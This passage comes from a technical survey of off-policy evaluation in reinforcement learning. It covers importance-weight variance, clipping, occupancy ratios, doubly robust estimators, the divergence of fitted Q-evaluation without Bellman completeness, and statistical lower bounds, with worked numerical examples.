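Language-model training is a practical example, since the weight of a generated text is a product over its tokens (the word fragments the model produces one at a time). Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using texts from copies of the model that were up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, and then the model's reward and accuracy dropped sharply. This happened even though they had capped the weights at 8, which delayed the collapse longer than the other capping and filtering rules they tried. They were improving a policy rather than evaluating one,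 but the weights have the same form.

### Reducing the variance

Per-step weighting uses the fact that a reward can't depend on later actions. It multiplies the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to step $t$:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)}\right)r_t.$$

The estimate stays unbiased because the omitted ratios average 1 regardless of what happened before. If each of the ten steps in the example can earn up to 0.1, without discounting, the quantity that bounds the variance falls from 27,350 to about 910. The 100,000 episodes are then equivalent to about 110 instead of four. The growth is still exponential because the last reward is still weighted by the full product of ratios. Per-step weighting does not reduce the variance when the only outcome comes at the end, such as survival to discharge.

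Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights. The estimate is then a weighted average of observed rewards, so it cannot leave their range, and it is exactly right when all rewards are equal. Metelli and colleagues point out that its variance is finite even if the chi-square divergence is infinite. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 204 with ordinary weights and 0.24 with self-normalised ones on one simulated robot-arm task, and 5.8 against 0.004 on another. Part of this gain may come from errors in the estimated behaviour policy, because self-normalising cancels any factor common to all the weights. It also biases the estimate towards the logged average when a few records have most of the weight. With a single record, the weight cancels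 and the estimate is the logged reward.

*Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap $c$ with $c$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, this lowers the expected estimate by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[(w-c)_+\,r]\;\le\;R\,\mathbb{E}_Q[(w-c)_+],$$

where $(w-c)_+$ is the amount by which a weight exceeds the cap. For the ten-step example with 100,000 episodes and total rewards between 0 and 1, the trade-off looks like this:

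| Cap | Largest possible bias | Mean squared weight | Bound on standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27,350 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 1,260 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 192 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.014 |

A low cap on the weights produces an estimate with low variance that may be badly wrong, sometimes more so than the uncorrected average. In the one-step example, a cap of 3 lowers the expected estimate to 0.54, further from the true 0.70 than the raw average of 0.62. The estimate falls because the clipped weights average only 0.8. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights brings it back to about 0.68.

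The right cap depends on the rewards in the clipped episodes, which are the ones with the least data. If the behaviour policy is known, though, an analyst can estimate the largest possible bias from the log. This bias is $R$ times the amount by which the average clipped weight falls below 1, and the average is easy to estimate because clipped weights have low variance. An analyst who reports a clipped estimate should also report this shortfall.

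Another option for one-step problems is to weight records by outcome. In *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023) replace the action ratio with $w(y)$, the probability of outcome $y$ under the target policy divided by its probability in the log. This equals the average action ratio among logged records with that outcome. They prove that the variance is never higher than with action ratios if both sets of weights are known exactly. For example, when actions don't affect outcomes, every weight is 1 and reweighting adds no noise.

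The advantage depends heavily on having exact weights. In the running example, the weight for a success is $0.70/0.62=1.13$, and anyone who knew that number could multiply it by the logged success rate to get the answer. In practice, an analyst has to learn the weights by regression. If the outcome is yes-or-no and the analyst uses the same records to learn the weights and compute the estimate, the result is identical to the ordinary weighted estimate. Taufiq and colleagues learn the weights on separate data and show that the advantage returns if there is enough of that data, so the method mainly helps when the regression can pool many similar outcomes.

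### Weighting by occupancy

The same kind of averaging can remove the product of weights in long problems. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, the history that led there is irrelevant, and every trajectory passing through a given pair can use the same average weight. That average is the occupancy ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, and the value is

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\!\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\,r\right].$$

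Liu and colleagues introduced this approach for long-run problems in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, using ratios of state distributions.

How much it helps depends on whether different histories lead to the same states. If actions in the running example affect only the immediate reward, both policies visit the same states. The ratio is then 0.556 or 5, and the mean squared weight stays at 2.78 for any horizon. If the state instead records every past action, no two histories share a state. The ratio at step ten is then the full product again, apart from discounting, so there is no benefit. With medical records, a more detailed description of the patient makes it more plausible that the current state contains everything relevant, but leaves fewer patients who are alike.

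Nobody observes occupancy ratios, so they have to be estimated. Most methods rely on a balance condition. Every state-action pair that the target policy visits is either a starting pair or the successor of an earlier one, so the correct weights satisfy, for every function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\{f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}[f(s_0,\pi)],$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the target policy's actions in $s$. *Minimax weight learning*, which Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2020), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed, searches a class of weight functions for the one whose largest violation over a second class, the critics, is smallest. It does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

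If the critic $f$ is the target policy's value function $Q^\pi$, the expression in braces averages to the reward, and the balance condition requires the weighted reward to equal the normalized value. So if the critic class contains $Q^\pi$, the error in the estimated value is at most the largest violation of the balance condition over the class. Uehara and colleagues also show that the weights needn't be correct for the value to be right. With $Q^\pi$ as the only critic, a suitable constant weight is enough. A small critic class is useful only if it contains $Q^\pi$, which is unknown. Enlarging the class makes that more likely but also makes the balance condition harder to satisfy from a finite log.

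Three papers from 2026 reduce these requirements in different ways. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) removes the need for critics. Its method, FORE, starts with equal weights. Each round takes the log with its current weights one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution, and fits a new ratio to the result by minimizing a KL divergence. The exact update multiplies the KL divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$ per round, and the fitting step uses the same divergence, so it doesn't undo this reduction. The main modelling assumption is that the class of ratios contains the true one or a close approximation. The log must still cover the target policy's occupancy.

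A more accurate ratio did not always produce a more accurate value. In a simulated problem with 10,000 transitions, FORE had the lowest ratio error of the three methods compared. But reweighting rewards directly with the ratios gave a typical value error of 0.43 for FORE, 0.32 for minimax weight learning and 0.54 for the older DualDICE. Minimax weight learning may have done better because its critics penalize violations that affect the value, whereas a KL divergence counts errors in the ratio whether or not they matter for the reward.

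*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) addresses the difficulty of validating ratio estimates. A regression on outcomes can be checked against held-out outcomes, but a log contains no observed ratios, so there is no standard way to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest that a poor estimate may still rank state-action pairs correctly even if the sizes of the weights are wrong. Their procedure keeps the ranking and uses the balance condition to learn a non-decreasing function that adjusts the weights. Clipping and rescaling are special cases of such a function, but here the data determine its shape. The procedure cannot correct a wrong ranking, and the value estimate remains noisy where overlap is thin because the true ratios there are large.

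*Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) learns a separate weight for each logged data point instead of estimating the ratio. Working forward from the first step, it chooses weights so that, for every function in a class, the weighted average over logged actions matches the previous step's weighted average over the target policy's actions. The class must contain the value function, but no class has to contain the true occupancy ratio. The error bound is the sum of the remaining mismatch and a noise term proportional to the root mean squared learned weight, with no separate penalty for the size of the class. A rich class can still increase the bound, because matching many functions requires larger weights or leaves a larger mismatch.

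### Doubly robust estimates

A fitted value function can take over part of the work. For a single decision in context $s$, the doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat Q(s_i,\pi)+\hat w_i\{r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\}\Big].$$

If $\hat w$ and $\hat Q$ come from separate data, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is $\mathbb{E}_Q[(\hat w-w)(r-\hat Q)]$. It is zero if either the weights or the value function is correct, and otherwise it is the average product of their errors. Suppose the analyst gives action 2 a weight of 4 instead of 5 and predicts its success rate as 0.7 instead of 0.8. Weighting alone would be off by 0.08 and the value function alone by 0.05, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.01.

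The variance falls as well, because the weights no longer multiply the predictable part of the reward. With correct weights, the variance in the running example is $1.68/n$ for ordinary weighting and $0.47/n$ for the doubly robust estimate with a perfect $\hat Q$. Sampling from the target policy itself would give $0.21/n$. The gap between 0.47 and 0.21 is due to policy shift. Even a perfect value function can't predict whether a particular trial will succeed, and the weights still multiply this randomness.

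Over many steps, the doubly robust estimator can use occupancy ratios instead of products of per-step ratios. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that this estimator reaches the best possible large-sample precision if the errors in the ratio and the value function both shrink at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. The product of these errors then shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate for sampling noise. Flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, which is one reason the estimator is popular.

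Distribution shift weakens the protection that double robustness gives, because it increases the errors in the weights and the values in the same places. In the error bound for the doubly robust version of FORE, the ratio error multiplies the value function's one-step inconsistency, averaged over the states and actions that the target policy visits. Where the log has little data on these states and actions, the ratio is large and hard to estimate, and the value function has to be extrapolated. Double robustness protects only against errors in estimating the weights or the values, so a change in the population needs a separate correction.

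### Actions the log never contains

Reweighting cannot account for actions that were never logged, because there are no records of them to weight. If the target policy puts probability $\varepsilon$ on such actions, the weighted estimate omits their rewards. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the estimate is too low by $\varepsilon$ times the mean reward of the missing actions, which is at most $\varepsilon R$. Self-normalising the weights implicitly gives the missing actions the average reward of the covered ones. The error is still at most $\varepsilon R$, but it can be in either direction.

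Agarwal and Kakade's result implies that other estimators face the same limit. If two worlds differ only in the missing actions, which always earn 0 in one and $R$ in the other, both produce the same logs, but the target policy's value differs by $\varepsilon R$ between them. Any estimator must therefore be off by at least $\varepsilon R/2$ on average in one of them. Only an outside assumption, such as the smoothness that Khan and colleagues use, can narrow the range.

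Small gaps in the log's coverage add up over an episode. If each decision has a 2 percent chance of being one that the log lacks, 18 percent of ten-step episodes contain at least one such decision, and the bias can be as large as 18 percent of the range of total rewards. The other 82 percent of the target policy's episodes still have finite weights, and the log can be used to estimate their contribution. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that a single unsupported transition makes the two trajectory distributions mutually singular, meaning that they do not overlap at all.

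For discounted problems, van der Laan and Kallus extend FORE to count only what happens before the first uncovered state-action pair. If $m$ is the share of discounted time before that point and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the normalized value $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ lies between

$$V_{\mathrm{cov}}+r_{\min}(1-m)\quad\text{and}\quad V_{\mathrm{cov}}+r_{\max}(1-m),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the normalized reward collected before stopping. With a 2 percent chance per step and $\gamma=0.99$, $1-m$ is 0.67, so two-thirds of the reward range remains undetermined.

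In simulations with 10,000 transitions and partly missing coverage, the median error in $V_{\mathrm{cov}}$ was 0.007 for this version, 0.12 for ordinary FORE with weights clipped at 20, and 0.32 for ordinary FORE without clipping. The comparison favours this version because the other two were not designed to estimate $V_{\mathrm{cov}}$, but it shows that clipping is a poor substitute for identifying which part of the target policy's behaviour is missing.

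### How much of the variance is unavoidable

Lower bounds separate the noise that a better estimator could remove from the noise that the log imposes on everyone. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) defines the standard benchmark for problems without contexts: the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee over all problems with a given reward range and noise level. In large logs the benchmark is proportional to

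$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w^2\sigma^2\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward for a given action. This is $0.47/n$ in the running example, the same as for the doubly robust estimate with a perfect value function. Simply averaging the rewards for each action and combining the averages with the target probabilities gets there too in large logs. The rest of the $1.68/n$ from ordinary weighting was avoidable.

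Small logs add another term to the error. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that the best achievable error includes the squared probability that the target policy assigns to a set of rarely logged actions. Its "Switch" estimator, which treats those actions separately, is optimal up to a constant factor at every sample size, whereas importance sampling has that guarantee only for large logs. In the earlier rare-action example, the logging policy has complete support, but a log of 500 decisions still has a 61 percent chance of not containing action 2, which the target policy takes 5 percent of the time.

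Evaluation is harder when contexts rarely repeat, because rewards can't be averaged for each context and action, and a high mean reward can't be distinguished from a lucky outcome. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) proves a lower bound on worst-case error without assuming that a reward model can be learned. Ordinary weighting and doubly robust estimates already match this bound up to constants, but it doesn't rule out large gains where rewards are predictable from similar contexts.

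In Markov decision processes, the unavoidable part of the variance depends on how much structure the analyst can assume. Uehara and colleagues note that, in the worst case, where states effectively record the whole history, the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with the horizon. For states that recur, Kallus and Uehara derive an efficiency limit that involves squared occupancy ratios instead of squared products, and show that older estimators can fail to reach it. In the version of the ten-step example where actions affect only immediate rewards and each success earns 0.1, the limit for 100,000 episodes is a standard deviation of about 0.0007, compared with a bound of 0.095 for per-step weighting.

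Assumptions about the value function lower the limit further. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves a lower bound on the error of every estimator, biased or not, when value functions are linear in known features and the logs are large enough. The bound depends on a chi-square divergence restricted to functions in that linear class. Differences between the logged and target distributions do not add to the bound if they leave the average of every function in the class unchanged. Two policies can therefore be far apart by the ordinary chi-square divergence and still be easy to compare, as long as the linear assumption is true.

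## Fitted value functions and the amplification of error

Fitted Q-evaluation uses no importance weights, so a rarely logged action can't inflate its variance the way it inflates the variance of a reweighted estimate. But each regression is fitted partly to the previous one's estimates, so an error in one round can grow in later rounds. In some problems it grows without limit, even with an infinitely large log and the true value function among the candidates.

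### The procedure step by step

The analyst needs logged transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_i')$ and a class of candidate value functions, such as all linear functions of some chosen features.

1. Choose a starting function $f_0$, usually zero everywhere.
2. For each logged transition, compute $y_i = r_i + \gamma f_{k-1}(s_i', \pi)$, where $f(s',\pi)$ is again the average of $f$ over the target policy's actions in $s'$.
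3. Let $f_k$ be the function in the class that predicts $y_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$ with the smallest mean squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ rounds, then average $f_K(s_0,\pi)$ over the starting states.

If the value function starts at zero, the first round estimates the immediate reward, the second estimates the reward over two steps, and so on. With $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about 460 rounds before the remaining rewards count for less than 1 percent.

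With unlimited data and no restriction on the class, step 3 would return the exact *value update* of the previous function:

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma f(s',\pi)\mid s,a\big].$$

The true value function $Q^\pi$ is the only function that this update leaves unchanged. Averaging over next states can't increase the largest error, and the discount shrinks it, so each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Repeated exact updates therefore converge to $Q^\pi$ from any starting function.

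A real regression misses the exact update by some error $e_k = f_k-\mathcal T^\pi f_{k-1}$. The next round's $y_i$ contain this error, discounted by $\gamma$, wherever the target policy would go next. Following the errors through all $K$ rounds gives

$$\hat J-J(\pi)=\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^j\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e_{K-j}(s_j,a_j)\big]+\gamma^K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(f_0-Q^\pi)(s_K,a_K)\big].$$

The regression keeps its errors small where the log has data, but the formula averages them over the states and actions that the target policy visits. Suppose that in the running example every regression overestimates action 2 by 0.1 and is exact for action 1. The average error over the log is only 0.01, because action 2 makes up a tenth of the log. The target policy takes action 2 half the time, so its average error per step is 0.05, which builds up to $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$ over many rounds. With the same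 regression errors, the final error for the behaviour policy would be 1.

Jiang and Xie give a version of this relation that holds for any function $f$, however the analyst obtained it. If $J_f$ is the value estimate computed from $f$, then

$$J_f-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big].$$

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value can be anywhere from 0 to 100, so an error of 5 is serious but limited. Errors become much larger when $e_k$ itself grows from one round to the next.

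### A two-state example

Suppose state A always leads to state B, state B always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. Then the true value of both states is zero. The function class has one parameter $\theta$, with feature 1 in state A and feature 2 in state B, so the estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Realizability holds because $\theta=0$ gives the true value function. The log contains only transitions from A to B.

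Each regression sets the value of A to the discounted value of B under the previous estimate:

$$\theta_k=0.99\times2\,\theta_{k-1}=1.98\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

An error of 1 becomes about 926 after ten rounds, and more data cannot help because the calculation already assumes a perfect regression. Starting exactly at zero would avoid the problem here, but with noisy rewards the first regression would miss zero slightly, and an error of 0.001 would grow to 0.93 in ten rounds. Jiang and Xie trace this kind of failure to a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

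Adding some of the missing data from B does not solve the problem. If half of the logged transitions start in B, both states have the same $y$ value, $1.98\,\theta_{k-1}$. Because B's value must be twice A's in this class, the best fit is $1.19\,\theta_{k-1}$ for A and $2.38\,\theta_{k-1}$ for B. The estimate for B is now too high, and only B's value enters the next round, so the error still grows by 19 percent per round. It shrinks only when more than 96 percent of the transitions start in B.

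When the log is split evenly between A and B, the shift is small by the measures used for importance weighting. A target policy that starts in A spends 1 percent of its discounted time there and 99 percent in B, so no occupancy ratio exceeds 1.98. Reweighting by occupancy would work well on this log, but fitted Q-evaluation diverges.

### The error formula for linear functions

With linear value functions, each round multiplies the existing error by a fixed matrix. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) derive the exact formula in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. Let $\phi_i$ be the feature vector of the $i$-th logged pair and $\phi_i'$ the feature vector of the next state with the target policy's action. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\lambda$ a small penalty on large parameters, and define

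$$\hat\Lambda=\frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad L=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i'^\top.$$

Starting from zero, the error after $K$ rounds is

$$\theta_K-\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}(\gamma L)^t\,\hat\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\zeta_i-\lambda\theta^*\Big)-(\gamma L)^K\theta^*.$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the random part of the $i$-th transition, the difference between $r_i+\gamma Q^\pi(s_i',\pi)$ and its mean $Q^\pi(s_i,a_i)$. (Wang and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term and an extra $\gamma$ on the noise, but the algebra gives the version above.) The formula multiplies the sampling noise, the effect of the penalty and the error of the starting guess by powers of $\gamma L$. In the two-state example with data only from A and no penalty, $\gamma L$ is 1.98.

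The error can grow even without noise. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 deterministic transitions with 100 random features and $\gamma=0.99$. The log covered all the features well, yet the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. With only 100 transitions, it grew much faster.

Wang and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this growth. For every linear function of the features, the mean square over the next pairs $(s',\pi(s'))$ must be at most $C$ times the mean square over the logged pairs, where

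$$C<\frac{1}{\gamma^2}.$$

They call this *low distribution shift*. It works because a regression cannot increase the mean square of the errors it is fitting. Moving from logged pairs to next pairs multiplies the root mean squared error by at most $\sqrt C$, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, so each round multiplies it by at most $\gamma\sqrt C$. (The log's features must also cover the starting states, but any finite constant is enough there.)

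The limit on $C$ is about 1.02 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1.23 for $\gamma=0.9$. A log drawn from the target policy's own long-run distribution has $C=1$, so in a long-horizon problem with $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ can exceed that ideal value by only about 2 percent. In the two-state example, $C$ is 4 when all the data come from A and 1.6 when half do.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) show in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* that stability depends on the eigenvalues of $\gamma L$ in the large-sample limit. If all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, fitted Q-evaluation succeeds with enough data. If any is larger, the variance grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, a two-state log with 97 percent of its transitions from B has $C=1.023$, just above the limit,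 but each round multiplies the error by 0.998, so fitted Q-evaluation is stable.

*Least-squares temporal-difference learning* solves directly for the parameters that another round of fitting would leave unchanged, so it does not need to iterate. In the two-state example with data only from A, the equation is $\theta=1.98\,\theta$, which gives the correct answer, zero. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this method works under strictly weaker conditions than fitted Q-evaluation, because it needs only that no eigenvalue of $\gamma L$ equals 1. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) derives exact convergence conditions for both fitted Q-iteration and ordinary temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the parameters in small steps.

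The direct solution can still be very sensitive to noise when an eigenvalue is close to 1. With 95 percent of the data from B, the multiplier is 1.003, and solving the equation magnifies noise by a factor of about 350. With data only from A, the noise hardly grows. Moving the log closer to the target policy's occupancy can therefore make this method worse before it makes it better. At a multiplier of exactly 1, Perdomo and colleagues show that a broad class of linear estimators fails even with infinite data.

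### Why Bellman completeness prevents the blow-up

Bellman completeness requires that applying the value update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. If the log has enough data to determine the parameters, the regression can then reproduce the exact update, even for state-action pairs outside the log. Apart from sampling noise, each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as exact updates do.

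The two-state class fails this requirement. Both states lead to B, so the value update gives them equal values, but the class can represent equal values only when both are zero. If both features were 1, the class would be complete, and each round would multiply the error by 0.99 even with data only from A, although the shift between the log and the target policy would be the same. Completeness removes the repeated amplification, but noise in the estimated parameters can still cause more error under the target policy than under the log.

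Completeness is harder to obtain than realizability because adding functions to a class can destroy completeness. In the two-state example, a class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding all multiples of the features 1 and 2 breaks completeness, and giving each state its own parameter restores it. All three classes contain the true value function. As Jiang and Xie point out, this differs from ordinary regression, where a richer class never makes the best available fit worse. Choosing a larger network in response to a poor fit may make fitted Q-evaluation less stable.

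Some problems do have complete classes. One example is a *linear MDP*, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. A class with a separate parameter for every state-action pair is also complete, but it is practical only when there are few pairs.

Small violations of completeness don't have to ruin the estimate. Older error bounds include a term for the worst violation anywhere in the class, and more data does not reduce it. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) replaces this term with a multiplier. The multiplier depends on how much of the difference between a function $f$ and its value update lies outside what the class can represent. If $b$ is the largest such fraction for any $f$ in the class, and the class contains the true value function, the usual error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-b)$, which is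 about 3.3 when $b=0.7$.

The bound applies to fitted Q-evaluation only when fitted Q-evaluation converges. For the half-and-half two-state log, $b$ is 0.90 and the factor is about 10, but fitted Q-evaluation diverges, so the bound does not apply to it. Zanette's result also covers a minimax method that targets the same solution without iterating, but its solution can be hard to compute with neural networks.

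### When no estimator can succeed

Under one natural definition of good data, no algorithm can evaluate a policy sample-efficiently from realizability and good data alone. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that the value function of every policy, not only the target policy, is linear in $d$ known features, and that the log covers all feature directions as evenly as possible. Ordinary least squares would then be accurate for a one-step problem, but over $H$ steps any estimator needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate the value within a constant error.

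The proof uses a problem with $m=d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The target policy visits only the special states. The log contains only ordinary states, each equally often, with both actions equally common. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's special state and the second leads to an ordinary state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by $\sqrt m$. If the first action has value $v$ in every ordinary state, a linear value function gives the special state the value $\sqrt m\,v$.

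The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step, where the reward in ordinary states is 1 or −1, with a mean of either zero or $m^{-H/2}$. The value grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each step back to the start, so the target policy's value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With 20 features and 10 steps, telling the two cases apart is like telling a fair coin from one that comes up heads with probability 0.500005, which takes on the order of $10^{10}$ observations.

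The target policy visits only states that the log lacks, so its occupancy ratio is infinite. That alone does not explain the result, because a correct linear model can normally predict well at points it has never seen if the data cover the features. Here, each extrapolation is exact in principle, but ten in a row multiply a tiny statistical error by 100,000. Perdomo and colleagues cite a later version by Amortila and colleagues for discounted problems, in which even infinite data are not enough.

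Wang, Foster and Kakade also prove an upper bound on the squared error of a step-by-step version of fitted Q-evaluation. The bound contains the product of the shift constants at all steps. If each constant is 1.1, the product is about 2.6 over ten steps and 13,800 over a hundred.

### What whole trajectories add

A positive result is possible with stronger data. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, keep the assumption that every policy's value function is linear in known features. They replace coverage of features with *concentrability*, which here means that no policy reaches any state-action pair more than $C_0$ times as often as the behaviour policy does at the same step. The special states in the lower-bound example violate this for any finite $C_0$. Tkachuk and colleagues also require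 whole trajectories instead of separate transitions, and a known behaviour policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of trajectories they need for an error of $\epsilon$ is then

$$n\approx\frac{C_0^5H^7d^3}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Tkachuk and colleagues cite two results showing that concentrability alone is not enough. Foster and colleagues show that the amount of data required can still grow with the number of states when the data consist of separate transitions. Jia and colleagues show that whole trajectories don't help enough if only the target policy's value function is realizable.

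| Form of the log | What the log covers | Policies with realizable value functions | Data required in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transitions | Feature directions | All | Exponential in the horizon |
| Separate transitions | State-action pairs | All | Grows with the number of states |
| Whole trajectories | State-action pairs | Target policy only | Exponential in the horizon |
| Whole trajectories, known behaviour policy | State-action pairs | All | Polynomial in the horizon, features and $C_0$ |

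The trajectories help with states where the choice of action hardly affects the total reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives 0.5 now and leads to a state with value 0.5. Both actions have value 1, so they may have identical features. But applying one value update to an incorrect function can give the two actions different values, which a linear function of those features cannot represent. Completeness then fails even though every true value function is linear.

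Tkachuk and colleagues skip such states, which does little harm because the actions there have nearly equal values. Starting from a state-action pair, their method adds up the logged rewards until the trajectory reaches a state where the choice of action matters, and only then uses an estimated value. This sum requires consecutive steps from the same trajectory. With the right set of skipped states, the class is effectively complete.

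The states to skip aren't given in advance, so the algorithm searches over many possible rules for choosing them. Among the rules consistent with the data, it picks the one for which it estimates that following the behaviour policy in the skipped states changes the target policy's value least. It needs the behaviour policy as an input to make this comparison.

For now, the result is mainly of theoretical interest, because Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to run the method and the bound is very large even for moderate problems. With 20 features, 10 steps, $C_0=5$ and $\epsilon=1$, the bound is about $2.5\times10^{14}$ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is more than the $10^{10}$ samples in the exponential lower bound. The polynomial bound is smaller than the exponential one only from about 16 steps.

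### An early test on control tasks

The lower bounds use artificial problems, so Wang and colleagues tested in 2021 whether errors also grow in standard simulated control tasks. They used six tasks from OpenAI's Gym suite, including the walking robot Walker2d and the hopping robot Hopper. For each task, they trained a target policy online. The features were the last hidden layer of the value network from the same training run, which should represent the target policy's value function well.

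Every log contained one million samples from the target policy. The researchers then added up to two million samples from random behaviour and estimated the values of 100 randomly chosen states. They tried five penalty strengths and reported the best, which they could identify only because they knew the true values. The root mean squared errors of least-squares temporal-difference learning were:

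| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 13.88 |
| 0.5 million | 9.38 | 32.73 |
| 1 million | 13.18 | 45.61 |
| 2 million | 16.86 | 67.78 |

The average true values were about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d. As a share of these values, the error rose from 0.7 to 5 percent on Hopper and from 4 to 20 percent on Walker2d. The million target-policy samples stayed in the data throughout, so adding correct data about other states and actions should have done little harm if the features had been adequate in the sense these methods require. Fitted Q-evaluation also generally got worse, and in some runs its error grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

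In a second experiment, the researchers instead added one million samples from a weaker policy, and they repeated this with four weaker policies per task. They asked whether fitted Q-evaluation was accurate enough to tell the target policy from the weaker one. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, its error was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, and in nine the error exceeded 1,000. All four comparisons succeeded on HalfCheetah, where the differences in value were large.

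This test is somewhat harsh. It measures the root mean square error over states, while comparing policies requires only their average values, in which errors of opposite sign cancel. On Hopper, two of the supposedly weaker policies were also slightly better than the target policy, so those comparisons could not have succeeded. Neither point explains the errors above 1,000.

Wang and colleagues remark that importance sampling would have worked in these experiments. At least 30 percent of each log came from the target policy, so the correct weights, computed against the whole mixture of policies, could not exceed about 3.3. They consider this share too favourable to expect in practice. Even so, the logs contained enough information for an accurate estimate, and the regression methods failed to use it.

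### Weighting the regression by occupancy

A newer remedy changes only how much each record counts in the regression. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, choose $f_k$ to minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_i\hat w(s_i,a_i)\big\{r_i+\gamma f_{k-1}(s_i',\pi)-f(s_i,a_i)\big\}^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is an estimated occupancy ratio. The occupancy in question, $d_\beta$, is that of a process that starts in a logged state and follows the target policy, with its own discount factor $\beta$.

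The weights produce the low shift that Wang and colleagues had to assume. A share $\beta$ of the occupancy $d_\beta$ comes from moving one step ahead from pairs distributed as $d_\beta$. The distribution one step ahead is therefore at most $1/\beta$ times $d_\beta$ at any pair, so the shift constant $C$ is at most $1/\beta$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\gamma^2$, the condition $C<1/\gamma^2$ holds automatically, and each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is 0.995 for $\beta=\gamma=0.99$.

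In the two-state log with half its transitions from A and half from B, the correct weights are 0.01 for transitions from A and 1.99 for those from B. These weights reduce the multiplier from 1.19 to 0.991, so the error shrinks instead of growing. If the log contains only transitions from A, reweighting cannot help.

The method therefore needs coverage of the target policy's occupancy and a good estimate of the occupancy ratio, which comes from the FORE method. The theory also requires the function class to be convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Standard neural networks of fixed size don't satisfy this. Completeness is no longer necessary, but it still helps. van der Laan and Kallus show that errors in the weights matter only to the extent that the class fails to represent the value updates.

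Stability does not guarantee accuracy when the class only approximates the true value function. Under the bound, the final error can be up to $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$ times that of the best function in the class. For $\beta=\gamma=0.99$, this factor is about 200. A larger $\beta$ lowers the factor towards 100, but can make the weights more variable.

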